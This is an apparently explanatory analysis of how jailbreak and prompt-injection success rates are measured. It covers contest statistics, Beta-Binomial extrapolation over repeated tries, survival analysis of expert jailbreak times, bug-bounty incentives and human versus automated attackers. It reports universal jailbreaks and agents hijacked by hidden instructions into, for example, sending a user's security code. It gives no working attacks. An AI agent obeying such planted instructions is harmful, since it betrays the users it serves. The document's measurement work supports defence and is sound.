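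The median shows what a typical participant can do. But it would be the same if the most able participants reached none of the goals or all of them, so it is useless for judging the danger from the best attackers. It also can't distinguish between models when most participants never succeed. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the 414 less active participants averaged only about 2.5 successes each, spread over 13 models. The median participant probably had no success on most of the models, so nearly all the models would have a median of 0%.

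Contest organisers could publish each model's success rate separately for the most active participants and for everyone else, to show whether the models rank in the same order for both groups. Dziemian and colleagues found that the order stayed largely stable as the contest went on, but 50 people made most of the attempts, so this does not show whether the order would be the same for everyone else.

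The mix of attackers can also change from one contest to the next. Fredrikson told Kahn in October 2026 that attacking agents takes much more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did in 2024, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. If casual participants leave and the most able ones stay, average skill rises. In the example, going from five to ten very able people per hundred raises model A's average success rate from 5.9% to 9.8%. A company could therefore improve its safeguards and still see a higher success rate in the next contest.

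## How much attempts and time change the rate

People who make more attempts tend to succeed more often, even if they are no more skilled. On Dreadnode's Crucible site, for example, 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. Mulla and colleagues report that users tried an average of 3.96 challenges each, which makes about 6,630 pairings of a user with a challenge and about 32 attempts per pairing. One success is enough to solve a challenge, so the success rate per pairing is about 25 times the rate per attempt.

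The ratio of the success rate per user to the success rate per attempt depends on how hard the challenge is. On the easiest challenge, 28% of attempts succeeded and 95% of users solved it, a ratio of about three. On the hardest, 0.03% of attempts succeeded, but 14 of the 311 people who tried it (4.5%) solved it, a ratio of well over 100. People made an average of 177 attempts each on that challenge.

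Half of the site's users tried no more than two challenges, and half made no more than 18 attempts in total. Many of the 41.1% of users who solved nothing may therefore have stopped early, and their failure is weak evidence of what they could have done with more time.

### Automation or persistence

Mulla and colleagues also compare people who used programs with people who worked by hand. Users solved 69.5% of the pairings that involved any automation and 47.6% of those that did not. The researchers conclude that automated approaches work significantly better, but their sorting also partly separates persistent users from casual ones.

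The researchers divided each user's attempts on a challenge into sessions, starting a new session after any gap of more than five minutes. They labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 attempts, or more than 40 within a minute, and manual if it had ten or fewer. A trained classifier and two language models helped label the less obvious sessions, and the classifier relied most on the number of attempts. If any session was automated, they counted the whole pairing of user and challenge as automated. Someone who kept trying for weeks therefore had many more chances to count as automated than someone who gave up after five tries, who would normally count as manual.

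Extra attempts alone could produce the gap. If every try were independent and equally likely to work, doubling the number of tries would raise a 47.6% success rate to 72.5%. Automated sessions had far more than twice as many attempts as manual ones. Mulla and colleagues give averages of 472.5 attempts for automated sessions and 8.0 for manual ones, but the first figure can't be right for the 868 sessions they count as automated, because those sessions would contain 410,000 attempts, almost twice as many as the whole data set. If the manual average is right, automated sessions had about 72 attempts each, nine times as many. A person's second hundred tries are probably less likely to work than the first hundred, so this calculation doesn't show that extra attempts actually explain the gap.

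Easier challenges don't explain why automated users succeeded more often than manual users. Mulla and colleagues publish both groups' success rates for each challenge, which can be used to estimate how manual users would have done on the automated users' mix of challenges. They would have succeeded about 48% of the time, almost the same as their actual rate.

But users chose whether to automate, and those who write a program are probably more determined and better at programming. Mulla and colleagues point out a bias in the other direction, since someone who solves a challenge by hand in a few minutes has no reason to automate it. That may be why users solved 76.9% of the purely automated pairings but only 63.1% of those that mixed both approaches. The mixed group probably includes many people who wrote a program because they had failed by hand. A fair test would randomly assign people to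 one approach and give both groups the same number of attempts.

### From one try to a hundred

Even when an attacker does nothing but repeat the same method, the success rate after one try does not determine the rate after 100, because some goals may be much harder than others. Let θ be the chance of success per try on a particular goal. The success rate after N tries is then

R(N) = 1 − the average of (1 − θ)^N over all goals

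For a given one-try success rate p, the success rate within N tries, R(N), lies between p and 1 − (1 − p)^N. It equals p when each goal either always succeeds or never does, and 1 − (1 − p)^N when all goals are equally hard.

These limits are often too wide to be useful. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41%. If those are rates for single tries, the rate after 100 tries could be anywhere from 8.5% to practically 100% for Astra, and from 41% to practically 100% for Sol. An attacker who tries 100 times could therefore succeed more often against Astra than against Sol.

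### Predicting the rate after many tries

To narrow the range, Feng and colleagues estimate how much the chance of success, θ, varies between goals. They assume that θ follows a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The distribution has two parameters, α and β, and its average, α ÷ (α + β), is the one-try success rate.

We can derive the success rate after N tries by following a goal from one failure to the next. The first try fails with probability β ÷ (α + β). Each failure is evidence that the goal is a hard one, so the chance of another failure rises. After j failures it is (β + j) ÷ (α + β + j). Multiplying these chances gives the share of goals on which all N tries fail:

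1 − R(N) = β ÷ (α + β) × (β + 1) ÷ (α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1) ÷ (α + β + N − 1)

When N is large, the product is close to C × N^(−α), where C depends on α and β but not on N. Each doubling of the number of tries therefore multiplies the share of unanswered goals by 2^(−α).

The table gives the success rate for five sets of goals that all have the same one-try rate.

| How the chances vary between goals | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
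|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 1% chance | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| α = 1, β = 99 | 1% | 9.2% | 50% | 91% |
| α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 1% | 7.0% | 22% | 37% |
| α = 0.01, β = 0.99 | 1% | 2.9% | 5.1% | 7.2% |
| One goal in 100 always succeeds | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The rate grows more slowly when α is smaller. Once N is large, halving the share of unanswered goals takes twice as many tries if α is 1, but about 1,000 times as many if α is 0.1. Feng and colleagues write at one point that risk grows rapidly when α is small, which contradicts their formula.

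To estimate α and β, they try each goal n times and count the successes. If the assumptions hold, the chance of exactly k successes on a goal is

Pr(k) = (n choose k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) ÷ B(α, β)

where B is a standard mathematical function, the beta function. This is the Beta-Binomial distribution. Feng and colleagues choose the values of α and β that make the observed counts for all the goals most likely. They then extend the rate they measured after n tries to a larger number N. Dividing the large-N formula for N tries by the one for n tries removes C and leaves

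1 − R(N) = (1 − R(n)) × (n ÷ N)^α

For example, suppose 20% of goals have succeeded after 100 tries and α is 0.2. The share that have not succeeded after 1,000 tries should be 80% × 0.1^0.2, or about 50%, so the success rate should rise to about 50%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using three automated attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 and compared it with the actual rate. The average error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points, and the largest was about 6. A simpler method, which uses the share of tries that succeeded as each request's true chance of success, had an average error of 12.04 points. It never overestimated the rate, because it gives any request with no successes in 100 tries a zero chance of succeeding later.

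In five of the combinations, the actual rate was above 98%. In the other seven, the Beta-Binomial method was off by an average of 2.3 points and the simpler one by 17.2. With only 50 tries per request, the Beta-Binomial method's average error across all combinations was still 2.3 points. The method can also estimate how many tries an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In one case the researchers predicted 466 tries to reach 95%, and the actual number was 484. Two other predictions were off by 12% and 19%.

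This is good evidence that testers can predict the result of simple repetition on models that are fairly easy to break. Every combination in the test succeeded on at least 72% of requests within 1,000 tries, so it provides little evidence about the best-defended models. Some goals may be impossible to reach on those, whereas a Beta distribution implies that every goal eventually succeeds. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share u of unbreakable goals, which gives

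R(N) = (1 − u) × (1 − C × N^(−α))

Estimating u is hard. A goal with a 0.1% chance of success per try will fail 100 times in a row about 90% of the time, so after 100 tries it usually looks like an impossible one. After 5,000 tries, it would almost certainly have succeeded at least once.

Like the formula for repeated tries, the method does not describe an attacker who changes approach after each refusal. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the attacker program usually succeeded within its first one or two revisions or not at all, so further revisions added little. Making more attempts didn't help much either. On each of two Anthropic models, roughly 50,000 attempts with fixed ways of disguising a request succeeded at most 0.2% of the time.

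### Published rates for repeated attempts

Some of the clearest published figures for repeated attempts concern prompt injection. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of AI agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks. The agents came across hidden instructions while doing ordinary tasks in simulated workplaces. On five harmful tasks, such as sending a stranger the user's security code, the attacks' average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25.

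If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success on every task, the rate after 25 attempts would have been practically 100%. It was 80%, which means that the easy cases succeeded early and further attempts added little. CAISI found that attacks succeeded well over 57% of the time on some of the five tasks and much less often on others. The average is therefore a poor guide to the danger, since stealing a user's files does far more harm than sending a harmless email.

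Better attacks made a larger difference than repetition. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model on one set of tasks and tested them on others. The success rate rose from 11% with the strongest existing attack to 81% with the strongest new one. The new attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces they weren't designed for. The 81% is a rate per attempt, but it excludes the attempts the teams made while developing the attack. A test that limits attackers to one attempt per goal may therefore still allow them many attempts overall if they can practise on the same model first.

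According to VentureBeat, the document Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 reports prompt injection tests in which the model operated a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With them, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without the extra safeguards.

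A Beta distribution that matches the two rates without safeguards has an α of about 0.29. It implies success rates of about 50% after ten attempts and 74% after 100. If every case had been equally hard, the rate would have been 86% after ten. The Beta figures are only estimates, because fitting α and β uses both rates and leaves no data to check the fit.

Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, did much better on a set of 19 prompt injection scenarios from Gray Swan. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the results, puts the attack success rate at 0.1% after one attempt, compared with about 18% for Opus 4.6, and describes Mythos Preview's rate as still near zero after 100. If all the scenarios had been equally hard, a 0.1% rate could have risen to almost 10% over 100 attempts, so the near-zero rate after 100 is better evidence of strong defences than the 0.1% itself.

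### How long experts take

Testers can limit an attacker by time or computation instead of by number of attempts. Time suits human experts, who may spend hours studying a model between attempts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from about ten minutes in one search to more than seven hours in another.

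The institute's own expert red-teamers attacked both systems with requests about biological misuse, and the times are their hours of work. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the one on the second system, but it has not measured this. Davies, who presented the results for the team, calls time "a pretty rough metric".

The two times also measure different kinds of work. On the first system, the testers used a publicly known weakness, so the ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. On the second, they had to develop a new method. The roughly 40-fold increase shows that known attacks were no longer enough, but not how much harder it had become to invent one, because nobody measured how long that would have taken on the first system. A novice who knew about the public attack might also have broken the first system almost as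 fast as the experts did.

Chance adds more uncertainty because the comparison rests on one search per system. If the chance of finding a jailbreak is the same in every hour of searching, one search might succeed early by luck and another might take several times the average. A 42-fold difference between two single searches would then be compatible with a true difference anywhere from barely above 1-fold to about 1,600-fold. Skilled testers who work methodically are probably more consistent, but confirming this would require repeated searches by different people.

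The topic of a request can affect jailbreak time as much as the model does. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across recent models from different companies, the times ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. The institute attributes these differences mainly to how much effort companies put into defending a system, and finds that more capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards.

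The Decoder reported in 2026 that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Expert red-teamers found the jailbreak, which worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, so the six-hour figure applies to the earlier version, and the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The figure also can't be compared directly with the seven hours from 2025, which were for biology.

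The institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to Penligent, a security company that summarises OpenAI's account. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks the institute reported, and the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. It would be useful to know how long each new search took after OpenAI fixed the previous weakness. "Some within hours" describes only the fastest searches, and an average would have to include the slow ones and any that found nothing.

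### Attacks that stop before they succeed

If an expert gives up after ten hours, jailbreaking the model would have taken them longer than that, but how much longer is unknown. Statisticians call such a time censored. Medical researchers use survival analysis to handle the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. The same methods work for attacks, with a jailbreak taking the place of a death.

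Leaving unsuccessful attacks out of the average time to a jailbreak can make the stronger model look weaker. Suppose ten experts each spend up to ten hours on model A, and another ten do the same on model B. On A, nine experts find a jailbreak after six hours each. On B, one expert finds a jailbreak after an hour and the other nine find nothing. The average time among successful attacks is six hours for A and one hour for B, although B is harder to break.

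If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the correct estimate is

average time to a jailbreak = total hours worked by everyone ÷ number of jailbreaks found

which gives 64 ÷ 9, or about seven hours, for A and 91 ÷ 1, or 91 hours, for B. The estimate for B is very uncertain because it depends on a single success.

The Kaplan–Meier method does not need the assumption of a constant chance. It estimates the share of attackers who would still be without a jailbreak after time t:

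S(t) = Π (1 − d ÷ n), multiplied over every time up to t at which someone succeeded

Here d is the number of people who succeeded at that time, and n is the number who were still trying just before it. Suppose that six experts attack a model. Three succeed, after two, five and nine hours, and three give up, after three, six and ten hours. All six were still trying at two hours, four at five hours and two at nine hours, so

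S(10) = 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 31%

The estimated success rate within ten hours is 69%, and the estimated median time to success is nine hours. The median among the three successful attacks alone is five hours.

Mulla and colleagues report that users spent a median of 22 minutes on challenges they solved and 42 minutes on those they didn't, and suggest that successful users found effective strategies sooner. But easy challenges are also solved sooner, and users stop once they succeed. The researchers also found that manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6, but the manual figure likewise leaves out the 52% of manual pairings that nobody solved. The 22-minute median must come from a different measurement, because the median for all solutions would have to lie between 1.5 and 11.6 minutes.

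Testers also need to decide which hours to count. Mulla and colleagues measure solving time from the first attempt to the success, including breaks, even overnight ones. The UK AI Security Institute counts hours of expert work. Seven hours by the first measure may therefore involve much less effort than seven hours by the second.

Kaplan–Meier estimates rely on the assumption that people who stop would have done as well as those who continue, which is doubtful if people give up because they are making no progress. In the example, the estimate is 69%, but the true rate is 50% if neither of the experts who stopped before ten hours would have succeeded by then, and 83% if both would have. Testers can avoid most of this uncertainty by fixing the working time in advance and paying people for all of it.

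How to count a banned attacker depends on what is being estimated. If it is how long the filters would withstand unlimited attempts, the attacker's time is censored at the ban. A prediction of how many real attackers succeed should instead treat the ban as part of the defence and count the attack as a failure, unless the attacker can easily open another account.

Survival analysis can also show whether persistence helps. Among the attackers still trying, the share who succeed in each further hour may rise as they learn about the model, or fall, as it does in the Beta-Binomial formula, where each failure suggests a harder goal. With human attackers, the most able tend to succeed first and leave the count, so the hourly share can fall even if everyone who remains is improving. Testers would have to follow people of similar skill to separate the effect of learning from the effect of the most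 able attackers leaving.

Even when no attack succeeds, the hours worked put a lower limit on the average time a jailbreak takes. If the chance of success per hour is constant and experts have worked for T hours without a jailbreak, we can be 95% confident that the average is at least T ÷ 3. A hundred hours without success would suggest an average of at least 33 hours, while seven hours would suggest at least two hours and 20 minutes.

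## How pay, instructions and information change the rate

How long attackers keep trying depends partly on the terms that testers offer. Pay, instructions and information about the defence can also affect who signs up, which goals people choose and whether they report what they find. As a rough formula,

successes reported = N × H × λ × r

where N is the number of participants, H is the average number of hours each spends, λ is the average number of successes per hour, and r is the share of successes that people report. λ depends on the model, but also on the participants' skill and their choice of goals. A low number of reports could therefore mean that the model is strong or that the terms were unattractive.

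### Anthropic's invited attackers

The best-documented example is the bug bounty, or paid search for flaws, that Anthropic ran for *Constitutional Classifiers*. It tested classifiers that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 800 people applied. One of Anthropic's models scored the applications for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic then invited 405 of the applicants. Most of them said they had jailbroken models before, and some were full-time bug-bounty hunters. Anthropic counted 183 people as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

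Participants tried to get answers to ten questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail expected from a model without safeguards. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got answered, and a universal jailbreak had to work on all ten.

None of the 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak. Anthropic set aside 28 reports, mostly because they were invalid or off topic, and nine of the other 85 got more than six answers. When the researchers required full detail, no report got more than five answers, and the most successful person got six across all their reports. One report seemed to get all ten answers, but it relied on an error in how Anthropic had set up the system. Leaving it out makes sense when testing the classifiers, but a real attacker could have used the same error.

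The programmer Simon Willison objected on his blog that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The rule also meant that at most four reports could have won, because only four got an answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest.

Anthropic paid participants $95,000. It estimates from usage logs and a survey that they worked about 4,720 hours in total, with a likely range of 3,242 to 7,417. That is about 26 hours per active participant, at an average pay of $20 an hour.

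The researchers acknowledge that people might have found stronger attacks with better incentives, since an answer with half the detail earned the full reward. The scoring may also have made some attacks look better than they were. Many of the best reports got points with long or loosely related answers, which the researchers think would have been much less useful to a real attacker.

### The public challenge

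In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public challenge with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's page on *Constitutional Classifiers*, nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one.

| | Invited round | Public challenge |
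|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Largest prize offered | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Feedback on answers | One retry per report | Automatic grading |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic's chart shows that 339 people passed the first question, so its participant count probably leaves out everyone who failed that question. If so, the share of people who cleared all the levels was lower than 4 in 339.

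The comparison can't show that a public contest or a larger prize produces more jailbreaks, because the system under attack also changed. The classifiers in the invited round were so strict that they refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The public challenge covered only chemical weapons, and probably used newer classifiers that refused far fewer harmless requests. Its participants could also check their answers with an automatic grader, which Anthropic says made the task easier.

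Even if everything else had been equal, the difference could be due to chance. If universal jailbreaks were equally likely per hour in both rounds, the only one found had a 44% chance of turning up in the public round. Anthropic announced the prizes on the third day and the first person cleared all the levels on the sixth, but people may have needed several days of work with or without prizes.

### The 2026 programme

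In the 2026 follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic had people attack four systems, with eight questions for each. It counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Classifier that reads answers alongside requests | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
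| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones, and added a bonus for fuller answers. It also replaced four of the questions and gave participants the old questions and their grading criteria. This information should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, which suggests that the safeguards had improved. But the lower pay for partial jailbreaks may have discouraged people from looking for them.

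The last two systems are also hard to tell apart. If the final version had the same rate of vulnerabilities as the two-stage version, 198,000 queries would yield one or none about 48% of the time. The person who found the final version's only vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it, but the average across everyone's work is about 1,736 hours per vulnerability.

The two-stage version is the clearest evidence that a result can depend on the programme. Nobody in the bounty found an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The system had not changed, so the difference must come from the attackers, their tools, the terms they worked under or luck. Anthropic doesn't publish enough about the outside experts to separate these causes.

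### Larger rewards and more participants

A simple calculation shows how a prize could affect persistence. Someone who cares only about money should continue while

chance of winning in the next hour × prize > value of an hour's time

If an attacker's time is worth $50 an hour, a $15,000 prize justifies continuing until the chance of success in the next hour falls below 1 in 300, and a $35,000 prize until it falls below 1 in 700. Each failure suggests that the model is harder to break than the attacker had thought, so attackers offered the smaller prize should give up sooner. A prize that goes only to the first person to succeed is worth less to every attacker, since someone else may win it.

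Software companies have used bug bounties for longer, and Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, measured what happened when Google raised its rewards. In July 2024 the top reward went from $31,337 to $101,010. The researchers compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The average payment per bug rose 177%, and the number of bugs rose 37%, from about 35 to 48 a month. Economists express this response as an elasticity:

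elasticity = percentage change in bugs ÷ percentage change in payment = 37 ÷ 177, or about 0.2

Doubling the payment would therefore produce only about 20% more bugs. But the number of exceptionally good reports tripled, from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, an elasticity of 1.3. People already in the programme found more of the most valuable bugs. The number of newcomers hardly changed, although a few were unusually productive.

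The higher rewards may not explain all of this. Two Google programmes that kept their rewards the same also received 11% more bugs. When Wang and colleagues left out bugs in Google's cloud products, the overall increase disappeared, but the increase in the most valuable bugs remained. The elasticity estimate for exceptionally good reports is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 5.4.

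If jailbreakers respond in the same way, a larger prize for universal jailbreaks would lead people to look for them but would not greatly increase the total number of successes. A count of universal jailbreaks would then depend more on pay than a count of single answers would.

Results depend on the number of participants as well as their total hours. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) found that a person's chance of discovering another bug in the same programme drops sharply as they find more. A thousand hours split among 100 people may therefore uncover more bugs than a thousand hours split among ten. The paper also found that new bounty programmes reduce the number of bugs submitted to existing ones, so a company's results could depend on what its competitors are paying.

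Competition for attackers may be increasing. Gray Swan's autumn 2026 contest offered $300,000 in prizes for prompt injection, according to Kahn. Hale reported in *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* (2026) that OpenAI was also raising its bug-bounty rewards in November. Anthropic's top reward of $35,000 is about a third of what Google offers for the most serious software bugs.

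### Jailbreaks that nobody reports

People who find a jailbreak may also keep it to themselves or publish it instead of reporting it to the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, blame the terms that companies set. A person must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement before reporting a jailbreak involving chemical or biological weapons through OpenAI's or Anthropic's bounty. Participants need the company's permission to discuss their findings, even after it has fixed the problem.

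Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that capable people may be staying away for this reason, but their evidence is mostly anecdotal, such as an online forum comment from someone reluctant to sign the agreement. Anthropic also has an unpaid channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks that requires no such agreement. Each channel probably attracts different people. Some companies offer no useful channel. Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to Elon Musk's xAI in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

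Unreported jailbreaks weaken the evidence from a test that found nothing. After T hours without a success, the 95% lower limit of T ÷ 3 on the average time to a jailbreak holds only if people report every success. If they report only a share r, the limit falls to

r × T ÷ 3

For the 4,720 hours in Anthropic's invited round, this gives about 1,570 hours if everyone reports and 790 if half do.

Testers can avoid the problem by scoring the attempts in their own logs. Anthropic did this with a random 10% of the queries from its invited round, running them on several versions of the model. The queries succeeded about 16% of the time with no safeguards, 14% with safety training alone and 0.5% with the classifiers added. The rate without safeguards was probably this low because participants had reworded the questions so much that even an unprotected model often left out the required detail.

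### What attackers are told to do

Instructions can change a success rate by steering people towards particular goals. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested this approach at Google DeepMind with 225 people, who held 8,360 conversations with one model. For each conversation, a program randomly combined instructions on which rule to break, how aggressively to try, what kind of user to imitate and, for some rules, which demographic group to target. People chose their own topics within those limits. Google paid them by the hour, so they had no reason to rush.

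The researchers sorted samples of conversations from several projects by subject. Gender and race bias made up 25% of the STAR sample, but 4% of the sample from Ganguli and colleagues' crowd workers, who had chosen their own goals. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 21% of the crowd workers' sample and 1% of STAR's. The projects used different people and models, but the subjects of the STAR conversations clearly matched the instructions participants were given.

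People also broke rules they hadn't been told to break. In conversations about demographic groups, attackers who belonged to the targeted group broke the assigned rule 26% of the time and at least one rule 41% of the time. For other attackers, the rates were 29% and 35%. Neither difference between the two sets of attackers was statistically significant, so the definition of success mattered more than the attackers' background.

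Weidinger and colleagues varied how aggressively they asked people to attack but didn't publish success rates for each level. They also warn that detailed instructions may prevent experts from using what they know.

A newer paper, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, varied the instructions and kept the attacker the same. Researchers rewrote five sets of real instructions to cover three topics, each at three levels of detail. An AI model wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions, then refined them against five open-weight models. After failed responses were excluded, 20,812 results remained.

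| Feature of the instructions | Success rates |
|---|---|
| Description of the harm: broad, medium, specific | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Length: short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Examples: absent, present | 14.4%, 21.7% |
| Definition of harm: absent, present | 18.7%, 15.1% |

Only the topic and the description of the harm varied independently. The examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so their apparent effects could be due to other features of those five texts.

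The researchers also estimated that typical differences between models change the odds of success by a factor of 1.31, between topics by 1.24, and between instruction texts by 1.16. These factors would raise a 17% success rate to about 21%, 20% and 19%. They conclude that instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of model. But changing the topic also changes the goals, and the estimates come from only five models and three topics. Adding a much better-defended model would probably have made the choice of model look more important.

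The instructions could also change the gap between two models. On harms to personal autonomy, attacks based on a broad description succeeded 26.6% of the time on Mistral Small and 23.8% on an older Mistral model. With the most specific description, the rates were 21.4% and 9.7%, so the gap grew from about 3 points to about 12.

### What attackers know

Some attackers know how the defence works or learn which of their attempts succeeded, while others have neither advantage. Anthropic described its classifiers to the people in the invited round. Knowledge of the defence can raise the success rate considerably, as it did when Nasr and colleagues used a search program to attack the MELON defence. A company that expects its design to leak should test against people who already know it.

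Feedback also helps by showing attackers where to concentrate their effort. In most of the invited round, participants could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed. Suppose each of ten answers independently has a 70% chance of passing. The chance that all ten pass on the first submission is only 2.8%. With one retry, an attacker who knows which answers failed can redo only those, which raises the chance to 39%. An attacker who doesn't know has to redo all ten, which raises it to only 5.6%.

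Real attackers can see whether a model replied, but novices often can't tell whether a technical answer is correct. *Constitutional Classifiers* points out that novices might have to carry out the instructions to find out. Tests that grade the answers for attackers therefore overestimate what novices could achieve, all else being equal. An expert in the subject would need the grader less.

### An experiment on pay

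STAR assigned instructions at random, and the experiment with AI attackers ran every combination of its topics, levels of detail and original texts. But no published experiment seems to have randomly varied pay among people attacking the same model. The closest evidence is a 2015 study, cited by Wang and colleagues, in which Ho and colleagues varied bonuses for online workers. Higher bonuses helped when workers believed more effort would improve their results. Jailbreakers might respond similarly, but only while they think the model can be beaten.

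An experiment could separate the effect of pay on effort from its effect on who signs up. Researchers would randomly advertise a prize of either $200 or $1,000 for a successful jailbreak. After sign-up, they would raise the prize to $1,000 for a random half of the $200 group. Comparing the two halves would measure the effect on effort, because both had answered the same advertisement. Comparing the half whose prize was raised with the people offered $1,000 from the start would mainly show whether a larger advertised prize attracts better attackers.

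Everyone would attack the same model with the same harmless stand-in goals, instructions and maximum number of hours, but could stop early. The researchers would score every logged attempt, so nobody could hide a success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

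If 20% of people succeed when offered $200 and 35% when offered $1,000, each of the three groups would need 136 people, or 408 in total. With a 35% success rate in both $1,000 groups, the prizes would cost about $100,000, close to what Anthropic paid in its invited round. If the model were so well defended that higher pay raised the success rate only from 2% to 4%, each group would need about 1,140 people.

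A study with the same 408 people could also test the effect of instructions, if half of each group received general instructions and half received detailed ones. Testing whether pay changes the gap between two models' jailbreak success rates would take more people. Even with only two levels of pay, detecting a 15-point change in that gap would take about 1,090 people if each person attacked one model. Fewer would be needed if everyone attacked both models in random order.

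## Whether automated attackers can stand in for people

An experiment with people is hard to repeat, because another team will recruit different people. An automated attacker needs no recruiting or pay, and other testers can run it again with the same settings. If automated attackers behaved like the people a company is worried about, testers could rely on them and would no longer have to ask whom their recruits represent.

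A program doesn't have to succeed as often as people do to be a useful substitute. It only has to respond in the same way to differences between models. In terms of odds, the ideal would be

people's odds of success on model m = c × the program's odds of success on model m

with the same c for every model. Testers could then measure c once and run only the program afterwards. If c varied slightly, the program would still rank clearly different models correctly. If it varied widely, the program might pick the wrong model as the safer one. FAR.AI's random search and expert list ranked models in much the same order, but both drew on the same techniques. A better test needs people who choose their own methods.

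### People against six programs

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared human and automated attacks on defences for Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. The human attackers were experienced red-teamers working with Scale AI, and most had tested at least three leading language models before release. They had up to 30 minutes per goal and could hold a conversation with the model. A second person tried if the first had only partly succeeded, and another tried if a reviewer rejected the result.

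The six automated attacks sent single messages. Two of them used the model's internal calculations, which the human attackers could not see. The table gives success rates on 240 harmful requests, and the combined column counts a request as a success if any of the six attacks succeeded on it.

| Defence | People | Six programs combined | Best single program | People's odds ÷ combined programs' odds |
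|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% | 12 |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 28 |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% | 3 |

People and the combined programs ranked the three defences in the same order. But the difference between RR and LAT was only four goals for the programs, compared with 57 for people. Individually, three programs succeeded slightly more often on RR, two on LAT, and one equally often on both. The estimates of c in the last column range from 3 to 28. Someone who measured c on RR and applied it to LAT would have predicted a 57% success rate for people, when the actual rate was 75%.

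The fourth defence, CYGNET, was available only through its maker's service, and Li and colleagues did not run the programs on it. People succeeded on 70.4% of the goals. Its developers had reported 0% for several automated attacks, but Li and colleagues advise against comparing the two figures directly, because the developers may have given the model different standing instructions. With that caution, CYGNET appears stronger than RR against programs and weaker against people. Some of the difference between defences may also be due to who attacked them, since the mix of red-teamers changed from one defence to the next, with at least six people on each.

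Li and colleagues don't claim their results prove that people are better attackers. The people had a time limit, while the programs had a limit on computation or steps. People cost far more, and a comparison at equal cost might have come out differently. The researchers also checked the human successes more strictly. An automated judge rejected 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that reviewers had approved, so the human success rates are probably slightly too low.

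The largest difference was that people could hold a conversation. About 92% of their successes took more than one message, and their single-message successes amounted to only about 6% of the goals across the four defences. People might have found more single-message jailbreaks if they had been limited to one message, so the study can't separate the effect of human skill from that of extra messages. Li and colleagues left out an automated attack that holds conversations because its code was not yet available.

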